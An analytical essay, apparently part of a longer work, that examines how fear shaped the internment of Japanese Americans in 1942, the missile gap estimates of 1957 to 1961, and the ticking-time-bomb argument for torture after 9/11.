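In the autumn of 1941 Curtis Munson, a Chicago businessman working for Roosevelt's private intelligence network, toured the West Coast. He reported that there would be no armed uprising, but he expected some sabotage, mostly by agents sent from Japan, and "the odd case" by a local fanatic. According to Munson, intelligence officers privately thought only 50 or 60 people in each naval district were really dangerous. The coast had three districts, so the total was 150 to 180 people, or roughly one in 600 to 750 of those the army later removed. The report went to Roosevelt and the War Department a month before Pearl Harbor, though Roosevelt may have read only the attached five-point summary.

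Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle of naval intelligence knew the subject better. He had worked in Japan, had helped break a spy ring by burgling a Japanese consulate, and had informants among the Nisei. In January 1942, in a report from the navy's Branch Intelligence Office, he estimated that fewer than 3% of Japanese Americans, about 3,500 nationwide, might act as saboteurs or agents. The most dangerous were already in custody or belonged to a few groups whose members the navy largely knew, so the government could deal with them individually. Ringle travelled to San Francisco twice to see Colonel Karl Bendetsen, an architect of the removal, and failed both times. According to Densho Encyclopedia's *Kenneth Ringle*, DeWitt also refused to meet Ringle and his colleagues about a plan under which trusted Nisei would supervise the Issei.

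J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, told Biddle on 3 February that the demand for mass evacuation rested "primarily upon public and political pressure rather than on factual data". But Hoover also doubted that the Nisei would stay loyal in an invasion, and he passed on the views of his field offices, two of which, San Diego and Seattle, strongly favoured removal. In May, after the removals had begun, the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Sabotage Cases* (1942) quoted him as saying that they had brought "a greater degree of security". He may have meant it, or he may have been supporting a settled policy in public. He had objected that nobody had shown the removals were needed, but he had never denied that they would stop the people removed from sabotaging the coast.

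The claim of secret signals to Japanese submarines was the easiest to check, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which monitored radio traffic, had done so. Its representative in California found no active case of an enemy alien with a transmitter, and his colleagues reported that the army and navy had been mistaking each other's broadcasts for Japanese ones. DeWitt nevertheless told Stimson on 3 February that spies on shore were in regular contact with submarines that had attacked practically every ship leaving port, according to the internment commission's chapter *Executive Order 9066*.

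Searches of Japanese homes and shops also turned up no plot. By May 1942 the FBI had seized 2,592 guns, 199,000 rounds of ammunition and 1,652 sticks of dynamite, though one truckload came from a sporting goods shop. The Justice Department found no machine guns, no sign that anyone meant to use the dynamite in bombs and no dangerous person it would not have known about otherwise.

Some officials disagreed. The FBI's chief agent in Hawaii thought a Japanese victory might revive old loyalties in some individuals, but did not think Japanese Americans as a group would become saboteurs. The US attorney there expected even third-generation citizens to change sides, but did no intelligence work. Almost everyone whose job was to assess the threat thought it was small, and several pointed out that Japan preferred to use white agents, who would not be affected by removing Japanese Americans.

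### Hawaii

Hawaii had more reason than California to be afraid. Japan had attacked it, and its Japanese American population was larger and made up a far larger share of the residents.

| | West Coast | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|
| People of Japanese ancestry | about 112,000 | about 158,000 |
| Share of the population | about 1% | more than a third |
| Removed or interned | nearly all | fewer than 2,000, about 1% |

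Officials in Washington did want to do more. Knox called for the removal of everyone of Japanese descent from Oahu, the main island, and the National Park Service's *Manzanar* records that the government at first intended to move a substantial number of people from Hawaii to the mainland. Delos Emmons, the general who took over in Hawaii after the attack, said in a broadcast that there had been very little sabotage, and he scaled back the plans. Japanese Americans were a large part of the islands' skilled workforce, and ships to move them were scarce. According to *A War-Time Problem*, a wartime report on the Japanese in Hawaii, the army there had inducted about 1,900 of them, and most were armed.

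The comparison is imperfect because Hawaii was under martial law until October 1944. The army imposed a curfew, fingerprinted residents and tried civilians in military courts. A defender of the removal could argue that these controls made mass internment unnecessary there. That may be partly right, but it would mean the government had another way to guard against sabotage, though a harsh one that applied to everybody. The economic explanation weakens DeWitt's case just as much. In Hawaii, officials compared the economic cost of removal with the danger and decided against it. On the West Coast, Biddle warned Roosevelt on 17 February that a hurried evacuation would disrupt farming, tie up transport and need thousands of troops, but Roosevelt signed the order two days later.

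No sabotage by Japanese Americans was recorded in Hawaii or on the West Coast. If the danger had been anything like what DeWitt described, leaving about 156,000 of them free in Hawaii, near the Pacific Fleet's main base, would probably have led to serious harm.

### The courts and the altered report

Fred Korematsu, a welder born in Oakland, stayed in the area after the army ordered Japanese Americans out, and a federal court convicted him. On 18 December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three. Writing for the majority, Justice Hugo Black declined to use "the calm perspective of hindsight" to call the army's decision unjustified. In dissent, Frank Murphy noted that nearly four months passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and almost eleven months before the army removed the last person. Robert Jackson, also dissenting, warned that the principle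 the Court had approved would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official who could claim an urgent need.

On the same day, the Court unanimously ruled for Mitsuye Endo, a California state employee who the government admitted was loyal. It held that the camp authorities had no power to detain loyal citizens, but based this on the wording of the president's order and avoided the constitutional question. The army had announced the end of mass exclusion the day before.

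Black's appeal to hindsight was unfair because the government had not shown the Court what officials knew in 1942. In the first printed version of his *Final Report*, in 1943, DeWitt wrote that lack of time had not been the problem, and that it was simply impossible to separate the loyal from the disloyal. This was awkward because the Justice Department was about to defend the army's measures in court by arguing that there had been no time for individual hearings. John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, had the passage rewritten, and army officers burned the original copies, though one survived in the archives.

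The published version, released in January 1944, also repeated the claims about signalling. Ennis, who ran the Justice Department's unit for enemy aliens, told a colleague that it contained "numerous false statements" and that the government should not cite it to justify the evacuation. The Justice Department's *Memo regarding DeWitt's Final Report* accused the War Department of deliberately not showing Justice officials the report before publication. According to Densho's summary of *Memo from Francis Biddle to Harold Ickes on DeWitt's Final Report* (Biddle, 1944), the attorney general told the interior secretary in April that the FCC had refuted parts of the report.

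Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote for the Korematsu brief telling the Court that the department had information contradicting DeWitt. After McCloy's office objected, the lawyers' superiors weakened the footnote so much that a reader could hardly have guessed there was a dispute. The year before, Ennis had warned that keeping Ringle's findings from the Court might amount to suppressing evidence, but the department withheld them anyway.

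### The reckoning

In the early 1980s the historian Peter Irons and the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found these documents. Korematsu, Gordon Hirabayashi and Minoru Yasui, whose wartime convictions the Supreme Court had upheld, petitioned for writs of *coram nobis*, which let a court reopen a conviction for a fundamental error after the sentence is over. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel vacated Korematsu's conviction in November 1983, finding that the government had knowingly withheld relevant information from the Supreme Court. An appeals court cleared Hirabayashi in 1987. A lower court vacated Yasui's conviction without ruling on the evidence. None of these judges could overturn the Supreme Court's 1944 ruling against Korematsu.

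At about the same time, the commission blamed the internment on "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership", and in June 1983 it recommended payments to survivors. Congress agreed in the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, which apologised and granted $20,000 to each surviving internee. About 82,000 people received the money. By then, more than four decades after the internment, many of the Issei had died.

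In 2011 Neal Katyal, the acting solicitor general, admitted that his wartime predecessor, Charles Fahy, had failed to tell the Supreme Court about Ringle's report and the evidence against the signalling claims. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the Court voted 5–4 to uphold President Trump's ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent compared the ruling to *Korematsu*. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the comparison but wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and had no place in law. Some lawyers doubt that his statement formally overruled *Korematsu*, since the 2018 decision did not depend on it.

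### The defence from wartime uncertainty

McCloy and Stimson defended the decision for the rest of their lives. Stimson wrote in his autobiography that Japanese raids on the coast had seemed "not only possible but probable", and that nobody could be sure the raiders would get no help from people of Japanese origin. At the time of the decision, intelligence had just failed at Pearl Harbor, so reassurance from intelligence officers carried less weight than usual. Even a poll of the Northern California Civil Liberties Union found a majority in favour of the evacuation orders.

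It was reasonable to fear raids but not large-scale help from Japanese Americans, and even the military danger was smaller than people thought. The army's General Staff did not believe that Japan could sustain an invasion of the West Coast, and on 17 February Biddle wrote to Roosevelt that, according to the War Department's latest advice, there was no evidence of an imminent attack. Most supporters of removal had never seen the reports by Munson, Ringle, Hoover and the FCC, but the officials who made the decision had seen some of them or could have asked for them.

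DeWitt also had a personal reason to overestimate the threat. The army had removed General Walter Short from command in Hawaii after Pearl Harbor, and DeWitt said he was "not going to be a second General Short". Missing a real threat would end his career, while a false alarm would do him no harm. But he drew almost the reverse of the lesson in Short's case. Short had taken a war warning in November as an alert against sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easy targets.

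Others argued that the army had no time to sort the loyal from the disloyal. Murphy replied that in 1939 and 1940 British tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian aliens in six months and interned only about 2,000. When France fell, Britain interned many thousands more in a panic, but the tribunals showed that individual hearings were practical. In 1943 the US Army itself began screening Nisei in the camps for loyalty so that it could recruit them.

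Later defenders of internment, including David Lowman, a former National Security Agency official, rely on Magic, the secret American decoding of Japanese diplomatic cables. In 1941 the consulate in Los Angeles told Tokyo that it had contacts among second-generation Japanese Americans working in aircraft factories. Few officials saw such cables, so Lowman's side argues that Munson and Hoover judged the threat without the best evidence. This is the most serious argument for internment, but the cables were about spying through consulates, which closed when war began, and contained very little about sabotage. The consulates also sought agents who were not of Japanese descent. Japanese spying had been at least as serious in Hawaii, where the government interned very few Japanese Americans.

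Stimson and McCloy also said that removal protected Japanese Americans from mobs. There had been five murders and 25 other serious crimes against them between Pearl Harbor and mid-February. But McCloy told DeWitt in 1943 that keeping the peace was a job for the civil authorities.

Any excuse that the fears of winter 1942 provided for the internment had expired long before the camps emptied. The American victory at Midway in June 1942 ended any serious prospect of an invasion, before the army had finished moving people inland. In May 1944 Stimson told the cabinet that there was no longer a military reason for the exclusion, but Roosevelt did not lift it until after the November election.

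## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy and other Democrats wrongly said the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Early that year, American intelligence agencies had forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had only four by then.

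The supposed gap was frightening because the United States relied on bombers parked at a limited number of air bases. A few hundred Soviet missiles might destroy most of the bombers in a surprise attack, or let Moscow blackmail Washington by threatening one. The worry centred on 1961 because soon afterwards the Americans would have their own missiles in hardened sites, which were much harder to destroy.

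The missile gap followed a supposed bomber gap. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviets flew the same few bombers past foreign attachés several times. American analysts, who also measured the floor space of the bomber factories, came to expect 500 Soviet bombers by 1961. CIA economists then showed that the factories could not be producing nearly that many. In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan said that analysts who were sure Moscow wanted the means to attack decided it must have switched to missiles, and kept the figure of 500.

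### Forecasting missiles that nobody could find

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American monitors picked up nearly every successful launch from the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, so the agencies knew a good deal about how the missile performed but almost nothing about how many the Soviets were making or where they were putting them. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the National Intelligence Estimates, called this evidence "fragmentary and equivocal" in an unpublished note of February 1961. According to the note, which is among the papers in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but the weapon was too important to leave them out.

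They therefore estimated what Soviet industry could build. In December 1957 they judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In the February 1960 estimate, the low forecast assumed the output of one factory and the high forecast that of two, according to Parkinson and Potter in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA in-house history.

Analysts also worked backwards from the targets the Soviets would need to hit. In the February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would very probably do severe damage to the American bomber bases. The agencies thought that only a crash programme could produce so many, and they saw no sign of one. They had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test launches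 by the summer of 1959 but had counted 25. They settled on 140 to 200 missiles, which they considered enough for deterrence and for a pre-emptive attack.

The American intelligence agencies' main technical mistake was to assume, as they saw tests of the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, continue, that mass deployment would follow. The missile was huge and needed extensive support facilities, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. The agencies later judged that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

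### Reading capability as intention

At first the agencies projected how many missiles the Soviets could deploy. Critics then compared that maximum with the number the United States planned to deploy, though it could also have built more than it planned. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes this as comparing apples with oranges. In 1959 Neil McElroy, the defence secretary, told senators that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles. His successor, Thomas Gates, announced in January 1960 that the estimates now dealt with what the Soviets would probably do, and that there was no gap. Several senators suspected that the administration had changed the basis of the estimates to hide the danger.

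The new yardstick fixed only part of the problem. Analysts had no direct evidence of Soviet plans, so they guessed at them by asking what a given number of missiles would be useful for. The Air Force's intelligence chief went furthest, arguing that the Soviets could build enough missiles for "decisive military superiority" and would do so whatever the cost. Most of his colleagues rejected this forecast, but according to Kaplan they too believed that Moscow wanted to be able to strike first. Kaplan thinks this belief made CIA analysts reluctant to accept their own falling estimates, because 40 or 50 missiles would be too few for a first strike, which would cast doubt on their view of Soviet aims.

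Soviet records that opened later suggest instead that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and hid their weakness. The historian Timothy Naftali told the same panel that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to put more money into the consumer economy and cut conventional forces, while developing missiles that would not be ready for years.

### The forecasts and the outcome

The table gives successive forecasts of Soviet ICBMs. The late-1957 figures come from the Arms Control Association and count missiles. Most of the later forecasts come from the NIEs, which count launchers. The outcome comes from Parkinson and Potter.

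| Forecast made | By | 1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 | – | – |
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 500 | – | – |
| February 1960 | Majority | 35 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 35 | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA director | – | – | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | – | about 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | – | about 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Majority | – | 50–100 | 150–300 |
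| June 1961 | Army and Navy | – | "a few" | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Majority | – | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | – | about 50 | 250 |
| **Outcome** | | **4** | **4** | **91** |

The Arms Control Association puts the CIA's early-1960 forecast lower than the NIE does, at 36 missiles by the end of 1960 and 100 by mid-1961. The CIA's figures had fallen a long way since 1957, but the February 1960 NIE's forecast for mid-1961 was still at least 35 times too high.

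Sources also disagree about how many missiles the Soviet Union actually had. Parkinson and Potter count four operational launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, based on an analysis of the Soviet programme later in the decade. The Arms Control Association counts two ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960, the first of which went on duty that January. The counts may differ because one is of launch pads and the other is of missiles in service.

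In June 1961 the agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 long-range missiles, although some accounts say they discovered the true number that month. They cut the figure to 10 to 25, which was still too high, in the estimate dated 21 September 1961, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force held out for about 50, partly because its intelligence chief thought the Soviets must have the missiles to back up their aggressive foreign policy. But the September majority's forecast for mid-1963 turned out to be right, which suggests that the earlier errors came mainly from a lack of information.

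### A search that found nothing

In early 1960 a working group checked about 95 places where the Soviets might be deploying ICBMs. It confirmed only the test range, rated four other sites as possible, and rated none as probable. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, had learned from American contractors what deploying missiles involved. He judged that the large programme in the estimates would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps 500,000, and nobody had seen any trace of them. Analysts still concluded that the missing evidence did not mean the Soviets weren't deploying missiles.

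General DeWitt had made a similar argument about sabotage, but the analysts had a better excuse. Finding nothing is evidence of absence only if a search would probably have found something, and American aircraft had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower had halted U-2 spy plane flights over the country for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected missile sites, and these flights ended.

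Because the predicted force was so large, the failure to find deployed missiles was still stronger evidence against it than the analysts allowed. Photographs taken in 1961 suggested that the Soviets built launchers in complexes of eight, so a force of 140 would need about 18 complexes. If photographs covered only a fifth of the places where a complex might be, and each complex was equally likely to be in any of them, the chance of missing all 18 would be 0.8^18, or about 2%. At half coverage it would be about one in 260,000. The actual chance of missing them was higher, because the complexes would not have been scattered at random and in 1960 nobody knew exactly what one looked like.

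The Army's intelligence chief had already made this point in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. He wrote that much of the direct evidence was negative and that discarding it "leads to unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force blamed the negative evidence on poor collection. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, its analysts and generals insisted that large numbers of missiles could be in any territory that remained unexamined, a claim that only near-complete coverage could have refuted.

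In August 1960 the first fully successful mission of the secret Corona satellite programme brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that Khrushchev's ICBM force was practically non-existent. That summer satellites photographed the first new ICBM complexes, which were still under construction.

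### Boasts, budgets and an election

Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June. He bragged that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. Khrushchev may have known how well the bluff was working, because the Soviets had recruited William Whalen, an American army officer with access to the NIEs.

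Self-interest does not fully explain the estimates. The Air Force stood to gain from a high estimate of the Soviet force, since it would operate most of the American missiles built in response. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and had reasons to prefer a low estimate, and their estimates were closest to the truth. The CIA had less at stake than any of the services and was still wrong by a factor of dozens.

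British intelligence made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs from very similar, perhaps identical, raw material. American analysts therefore could have reached a lower estimate, and their assumptions must account for part of the error. This doesn't show that the British were better analysts in general. Their estimates of Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles were fairly poor for most of the period, while the American agencies found in 1961 that new evidence strongly supported their own.

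Secrecy kept the public from weighing the evidence. Eisenhower could not explain what the U-2 had found without admitting to the flights, and even after the U-2 crash he had good reason to keep quiet about the spy satellites. Newspaper readers knew mainly that Sputnik was in orbit and that American rockets kept blowing up. Air Force generals told Congress that the Soviets could wipe out the American bomber force.

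Kennedy was better informed than most people. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960. When Kennedy asked how the United States compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. In October Kennedy still told a television audience that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day rejects the common story that Kennedy was kept uninformed, but thinks he could legitimately take the Air Force's side while the matter was unsettled. The CIA still forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles, so a candid briefing would have given Kennedy reason for alarm. It is easier to criticize him for speaking so confidently about a question on which the agencies openly disagreed.

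### Daniel Ellsberg and the number four

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, began working on the problem in the summer of 1958 at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute with close ties to the Air Force. He wrote in his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), that he worked seventy-hour weeks and did not join the generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. Haydn Belfield, whose argument about the Manhattan Project appeared earlier, sees a resemblance to today's AI safety community.

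In an interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg recalled that his RAND colleagues took the missile gap for granted and thought Eisenhower, who doubted it, was a doddering old man. They believed that the Army and Navy were keeping their estimates low to hold down the Air Force's budget, and he heard people call this treason. In August 1961 he learned that Thomas Power, the commander of the American bomber force, believed the Soviets had 1,000 ICBMs. The next month someone at the Pentagon told him, without authorization, that the Soviets had four. He could not tell his colleagues at RAND, most of whom had no clearance for satellite intelligence.

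Ellsberg misremembered some details. He put the CIA's earlier 1961 figure at about 120, but the June estimate was 50 to 100, and the September estimate gave the Soviet total as 10 to 25, not the four he recalled. But he was right that the Soviet force was far too small for a first strike.

Ellsberg concluded from this that the picture of the Soviet Union as Hitler with nuclear weapons was wrong. Everyone had assumed that Soviet leaders would make any sacrifice to be able to disarm the United States, and 1959 to 1962 was their only chance to do so with missiles. The SS-6 was clumsy, but they could have built many more of them and chose not to. The agencies revised their view only in part. In the September estimate they still judged that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable and had merely decided to wait for a better missile. Both views are consistent with a force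 of four, but if the agencies were right, Moscow had accepted several years of weakness, which is difficult to reconcile with a plan for early conquest.

### What the fear paid for

Eisenhower had asked a panel of outside experts to study early warning and the protection of civilians. Its secret report, known as the Gaither report after the panel's first chairman, reached him on 7 November 1957, four days after the launch of a second Sputnik. The panel warned of a coming year of maximum danger and recommended raising the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Although the report was secret, the press was soon discussing it. Eisenhower did not adopt all of the panel's recommendations, but Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that his government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes in response to the Soviet successes.

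Not all of this was due to the gap. The Americans had flown an Atlas, their first ICBM, in June 1957, more than two months before the successful Soviet test. The flight failed, but it shows that the programme did not begin as a reply to the Soviet one. The first Atlas unit was operational in September 1959, before any Soviet ICBM went on duty.

The gap influenced the size of the force more, especially the number of solid-fuel, quick-launching Minuteman missiles. Ellsberg said that the Air Force had wanted as many as 10,000. According to him, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, believed that about 400 were enough to destroy the Soviet Union but feared impeachment if he went below 1,000. The government chose 1,000. Ellsberg also cited Raymond Garthoff, who took part in an official review of the new estimates in 1961. The reviewers concluded that American forces were adequate but did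 not ask whether they could be too large.

This is one man's account, given decades later, and Congress and the Air Force would probably have wanted a large force anyway. But McNamara did come to think the scare had been harmful. In a secretly recorded conversation, he told Kennedy that the missile gap was a myth created by "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy joked that he had helped to spread it.

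Belfield argues that the mistake plausibly brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years, the time it took the Soviets to begin their own build-up. This is wrong about development, because the Atlas was already flying. For stockpiling, five years is roughly the time between the American alarm in 1957 and the growth of the Soviet force from four launchers in mid-1961 to 38 a year later. But American deployment began in September 1959, only about three years before the Soviet build-up of 1962, and some of that lead would have existed without the scare. The Soviets were designing their next missile by 1958, so they would have built a sizeable force anyway, and the Americans would have responded once they saw it. The mistake seems more likely to have brought stockpiling forward by a year or two than by five.

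It is harder to know how large the two forces would have become without the belief in a gap. Ellsberg thinks that Khrushchev, who wanted to cut military spending, would have agreed to low limits. If so, the belief did more damage than speeding up the buildup by a few years. But Albert Wohlstetter, a leading RAND strategist who had warned that American bombers were vulnerable, found that American officials later made the opposite error. After the gap proved false, they underestimated future Soviet missile deployments for much longer than the three years or so in which they had expected a gap (Wohlstetter 1974).

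Belfield and Christian Ruhl take a more qualified position in a later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), accepting that some military sprints are justified and that some mistaken ones do little harm.

### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

Kennedy had defended his position by saying that in an age of uncertainty he would rather "err on the side of security". This reasoning assumes that building more missiles carries no danger of its own.

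On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, gave a speech, which Ellsberg had helped to shape, making clear to the Soviets that Washington knew there was no missile gap. The speech came during a Soviet Communist Party congress, four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline for a settlement over Berlin. Belfield, drawing on Ellsberg, argues that the Soviets took it as Kennedy's answer to that withdrawal and as a deliberate humiliation. On 30 October they tested the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. In this account, the speech helped to convince Soviet leaders that Kennedy was a reckless militarist, which contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Kennedy later put the odds of war in that crisis at between one in three and even.

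The bomb test is weak evidence for this argument, because Khrushchev had announced it on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke. The link to Cuba is more plausible. In mid-1962 the Soviets had only 38 ICBM launchers. But in 1961 they already had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba though not from Soviet territory. Moving some of these missiles to Cuba was a quick way to make up for the shortage of ICBMs, which Khrushchev could no longer hide.

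Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba, which the United States had tried to invade through exiles in April 1961. The American lead in missiles would have worried him even if Gilpatric had said nothing, and belief in the missile gap may have done more harm by enlarging that lead than the speech did by revealing it. Silence also carried a risk, because Khrushchev could have kept pressing his demands over Berlin with missiles he did not have. Bird and Bird count it as a success that his bluff was exposed just as the Berlin crisis was coming to a head.

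## The ticking-time-bomb argument and interrogation after 9/11

During the missile gap scare, the United States built more of a weapon it would have built anyway. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, fear of another attack led it to use methods that its own laws and treaties forbade. The CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and tried to force information out of them. Interrogators kept prisoners awake for days, shut them in boxes and waterboarded them, which makes a person feel that he is drowning. Defenders of such methods usually began with the ticking-time-bomb argument.

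In the ticking-time-bomb story, a bomb is about to go off in a crowded city, and the police have caught the man who planted it, but he won't say where it is. Should they torture him? Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, reported in 2002 that nearly every hand went up when he put a version of this question to audiences. The argument is that anyone who says yes has admitted that torture is not always wrong, so the only remaining question is how much must be at stake. Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, thinks the story also leads people to see the torturer as a conscientious public servant doing something he hates.

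A person can believe torture would be justified in the ticking-time-bomb scenario and still oppose any law that permits it. Much of the serious dispute is about the law.

### The case for a narrow exception

The philosopher Seumas Miller argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a single act of torture in an emergency can be right. Almost everyone accepts killing in self-defence, and being killed is sometimes worse than being tortured, since a torture victim may recover and live a long life. If killing is not absolutely forbidden, he argues, it is hard to see why torture should be. He also distinguishes the bomber from a bystander who happens to know where the bomb is, because the bomber is completing his own attempt at murder by staying silent. The bomber can also end the torture by talking.

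Miller's most convincing example came from a former Australian police officer. On a very hot day a man stole a car with a three-year-old asleep in the back, then abandoned it. After his arrest he refused to say where the car was. Detectives beat him until he told them, and they found the child dehydrated and too weak to cry, but alive. They knew they had the right man because he had property from the car in his pockets, and they could check his answer by going to look. In a similar case in Frankfurt in 2002, police threatened to torture a man who had kidnapped a boy. He told them where the boy was, but the boy was already dead.

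Some opponents of torture accept this much. McMahan (2008), for example, wrote in *Torture in Principle and in Practice* that the case against torture cannot plausibly be absolute. Miller himself would keep torture illegal. Laws have to cover many situations and many officials, and he expects that a law allowing torture would soon produce trained torturers and established procedures that would be hard to remove. A court could later show leniency to someone who tortured in a real emergency.

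In *The Torture Warrant* (2004), Dershowitz says that he opposes torture and wants less of it, but that American officials were already using it secretly and would certainly use it to stop a mass killing. He would therefore make them ask a judge first, so that there was a record and someone answerable for the decision. He expects that this would reduce torture. In the early 1960s, for example, the attorney general could tap Martin Luther King's telephones without a warrant, and Dershowitz thinks no judge today would sign one on such flimsy grounds. He also thinks a judge could act fast, and in *Warming Up to Torture* he proposes a preliminary warrant within minutes and a fuller review later.

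Richard Posner, a federal judge, preferred to keep the ban on torture but not enforce it in extreme circumstances, because officials would test the limits of any rule that permitted torture. Dershowitz replied that "extreme circumstances" can stretch to cover anything. He also cited *Korematsu* against Posner, arguing that the Supreme Court's approval of the army's order helped make the internment notorious, while a refusal to review the order would have left a worse precedent, that judges have no say over emergency measures.

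### The objections to a warrant

In *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz*, Elaine Scarry (2004) doubted that judges would refuse torture warrants. She pointed to the secret court that approves national security wiretaps, which had turned down one request in 25 years out of an estimated 25,000. Dershowitz's answer is that agents don't bring weak cases to a court they expect to refuse them, so a high approval rate proves little. Neither side can count the requests that nobody made. Dershowitz's own example is the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, later convicted over the 11 September plot. In August 2001 government lawyers did not seek a national security warrant in his case because they thought a judge would say no. The example is awkward for Dershowitz because the warrant rule may have held agents back when they should have pressed on.

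Scarry also proposes a test. An official who is sure enough to torture a prisoner ought to be sure enough to go to prison for it. If he hesitates, he learns that he was less certain than he thought. Immunity granted in advance removes this test. The threat of prison would sometimes deter a justified act too, but she finds it hard to believe that someone who could save a city would refuse for fear of jail.

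In *Torture* (1978), the philosopher Henry Shue admitted that he could not deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like the ticking-bomb story. But he added that artificial cases make bad ethics, and that torture has a strong tendency to spread. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), he argued that the story is artificial because it assumes that the police have the right man, that he talks promptly and truthfully, and that the torture happens only once. The story also leaves out the organisation that torture requires in practice, which trains people to do it and protects them afterwards.

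Luban argues that in a real agency a superior decides what counts as an emergency and a subordinate carries out the interrogation, whereas in the ticking-bomb story the same person seems to make the decision and inflict the pain. Superiors tend to leave the details to people lower in the chain of command so as not to know them. At Abu Ghraib, the American prison in Iraq, intelligence officers told guards to make sure that a prisoner had a bad night, and left them to work out how.

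### Six conditions

Torture saves the city only if all of the following are true:

1. There is a plot.
2. The attack is imminent. If it is months away, the police can use other methods.
3. The prisoner knows the missing fact. An innocent man may suffer longest, because he has nothing to give up.
4. He will tell the truth under force. A false address also stops the pain for a while, and he needs to hold out only until the bomb explodes.
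5. Nothing gentler would work in time, such as ordinary questioning, a search or a wiretap.
6. The information can stop the attack. In Frankfurt it came too late.

*Defusing the Ticking Bomb Scenario* (Association for the Prevention of Torture, 2007) lists similar assumptions and adds two more, that the torturer wants only to save lives and that the case will not often recur.

Suppose an official is 80% sure of each of the six conditions, and that they are independent. The chance that all of them hold is

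0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.262, or about 26%

He feels fairly confident about each condition, yet in about three cases out of four he would be torturing someone for nothing. If he were only 50% sure of each condition, the chance that they all hold would be 1.6%. To be 80% sure that they all hold, he would have to be more than 96% sure of each one.

In practice the conditions are not independent. The multiplication is still correct if each 80% assumes that the earlier conditions hold, as in "80% sure that he knows, given that there is an imminent plot". If the official judged each condition separately, the combined probability could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

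A common cause can raise the chance that all six conditions hold. Suppose that most of what the police believe comes from one informant, who has a 70% chance of being reliable. If he is reliable, each condition has a 95% chance of being true, and if he isn't, each has a 45% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six hold is now 0.7 × 0.95⁶ + 0.3 × 0.45⁶, or about 52%. The official gains from this only if he realises that he has one piece of evidence and not six. If the informant is unreliable, several of the conditions will probably be false at once.

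Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. When an attack is closer, a gentler method is less likely to work in time, but there is less time to break the prisoner and check his answer. A man who planted the bomb is more likely to have prepared for interrogation. If the chance that he tells the truth in time is 40% when the other five conditions hold, the chance that all six hold falls to about 13%.

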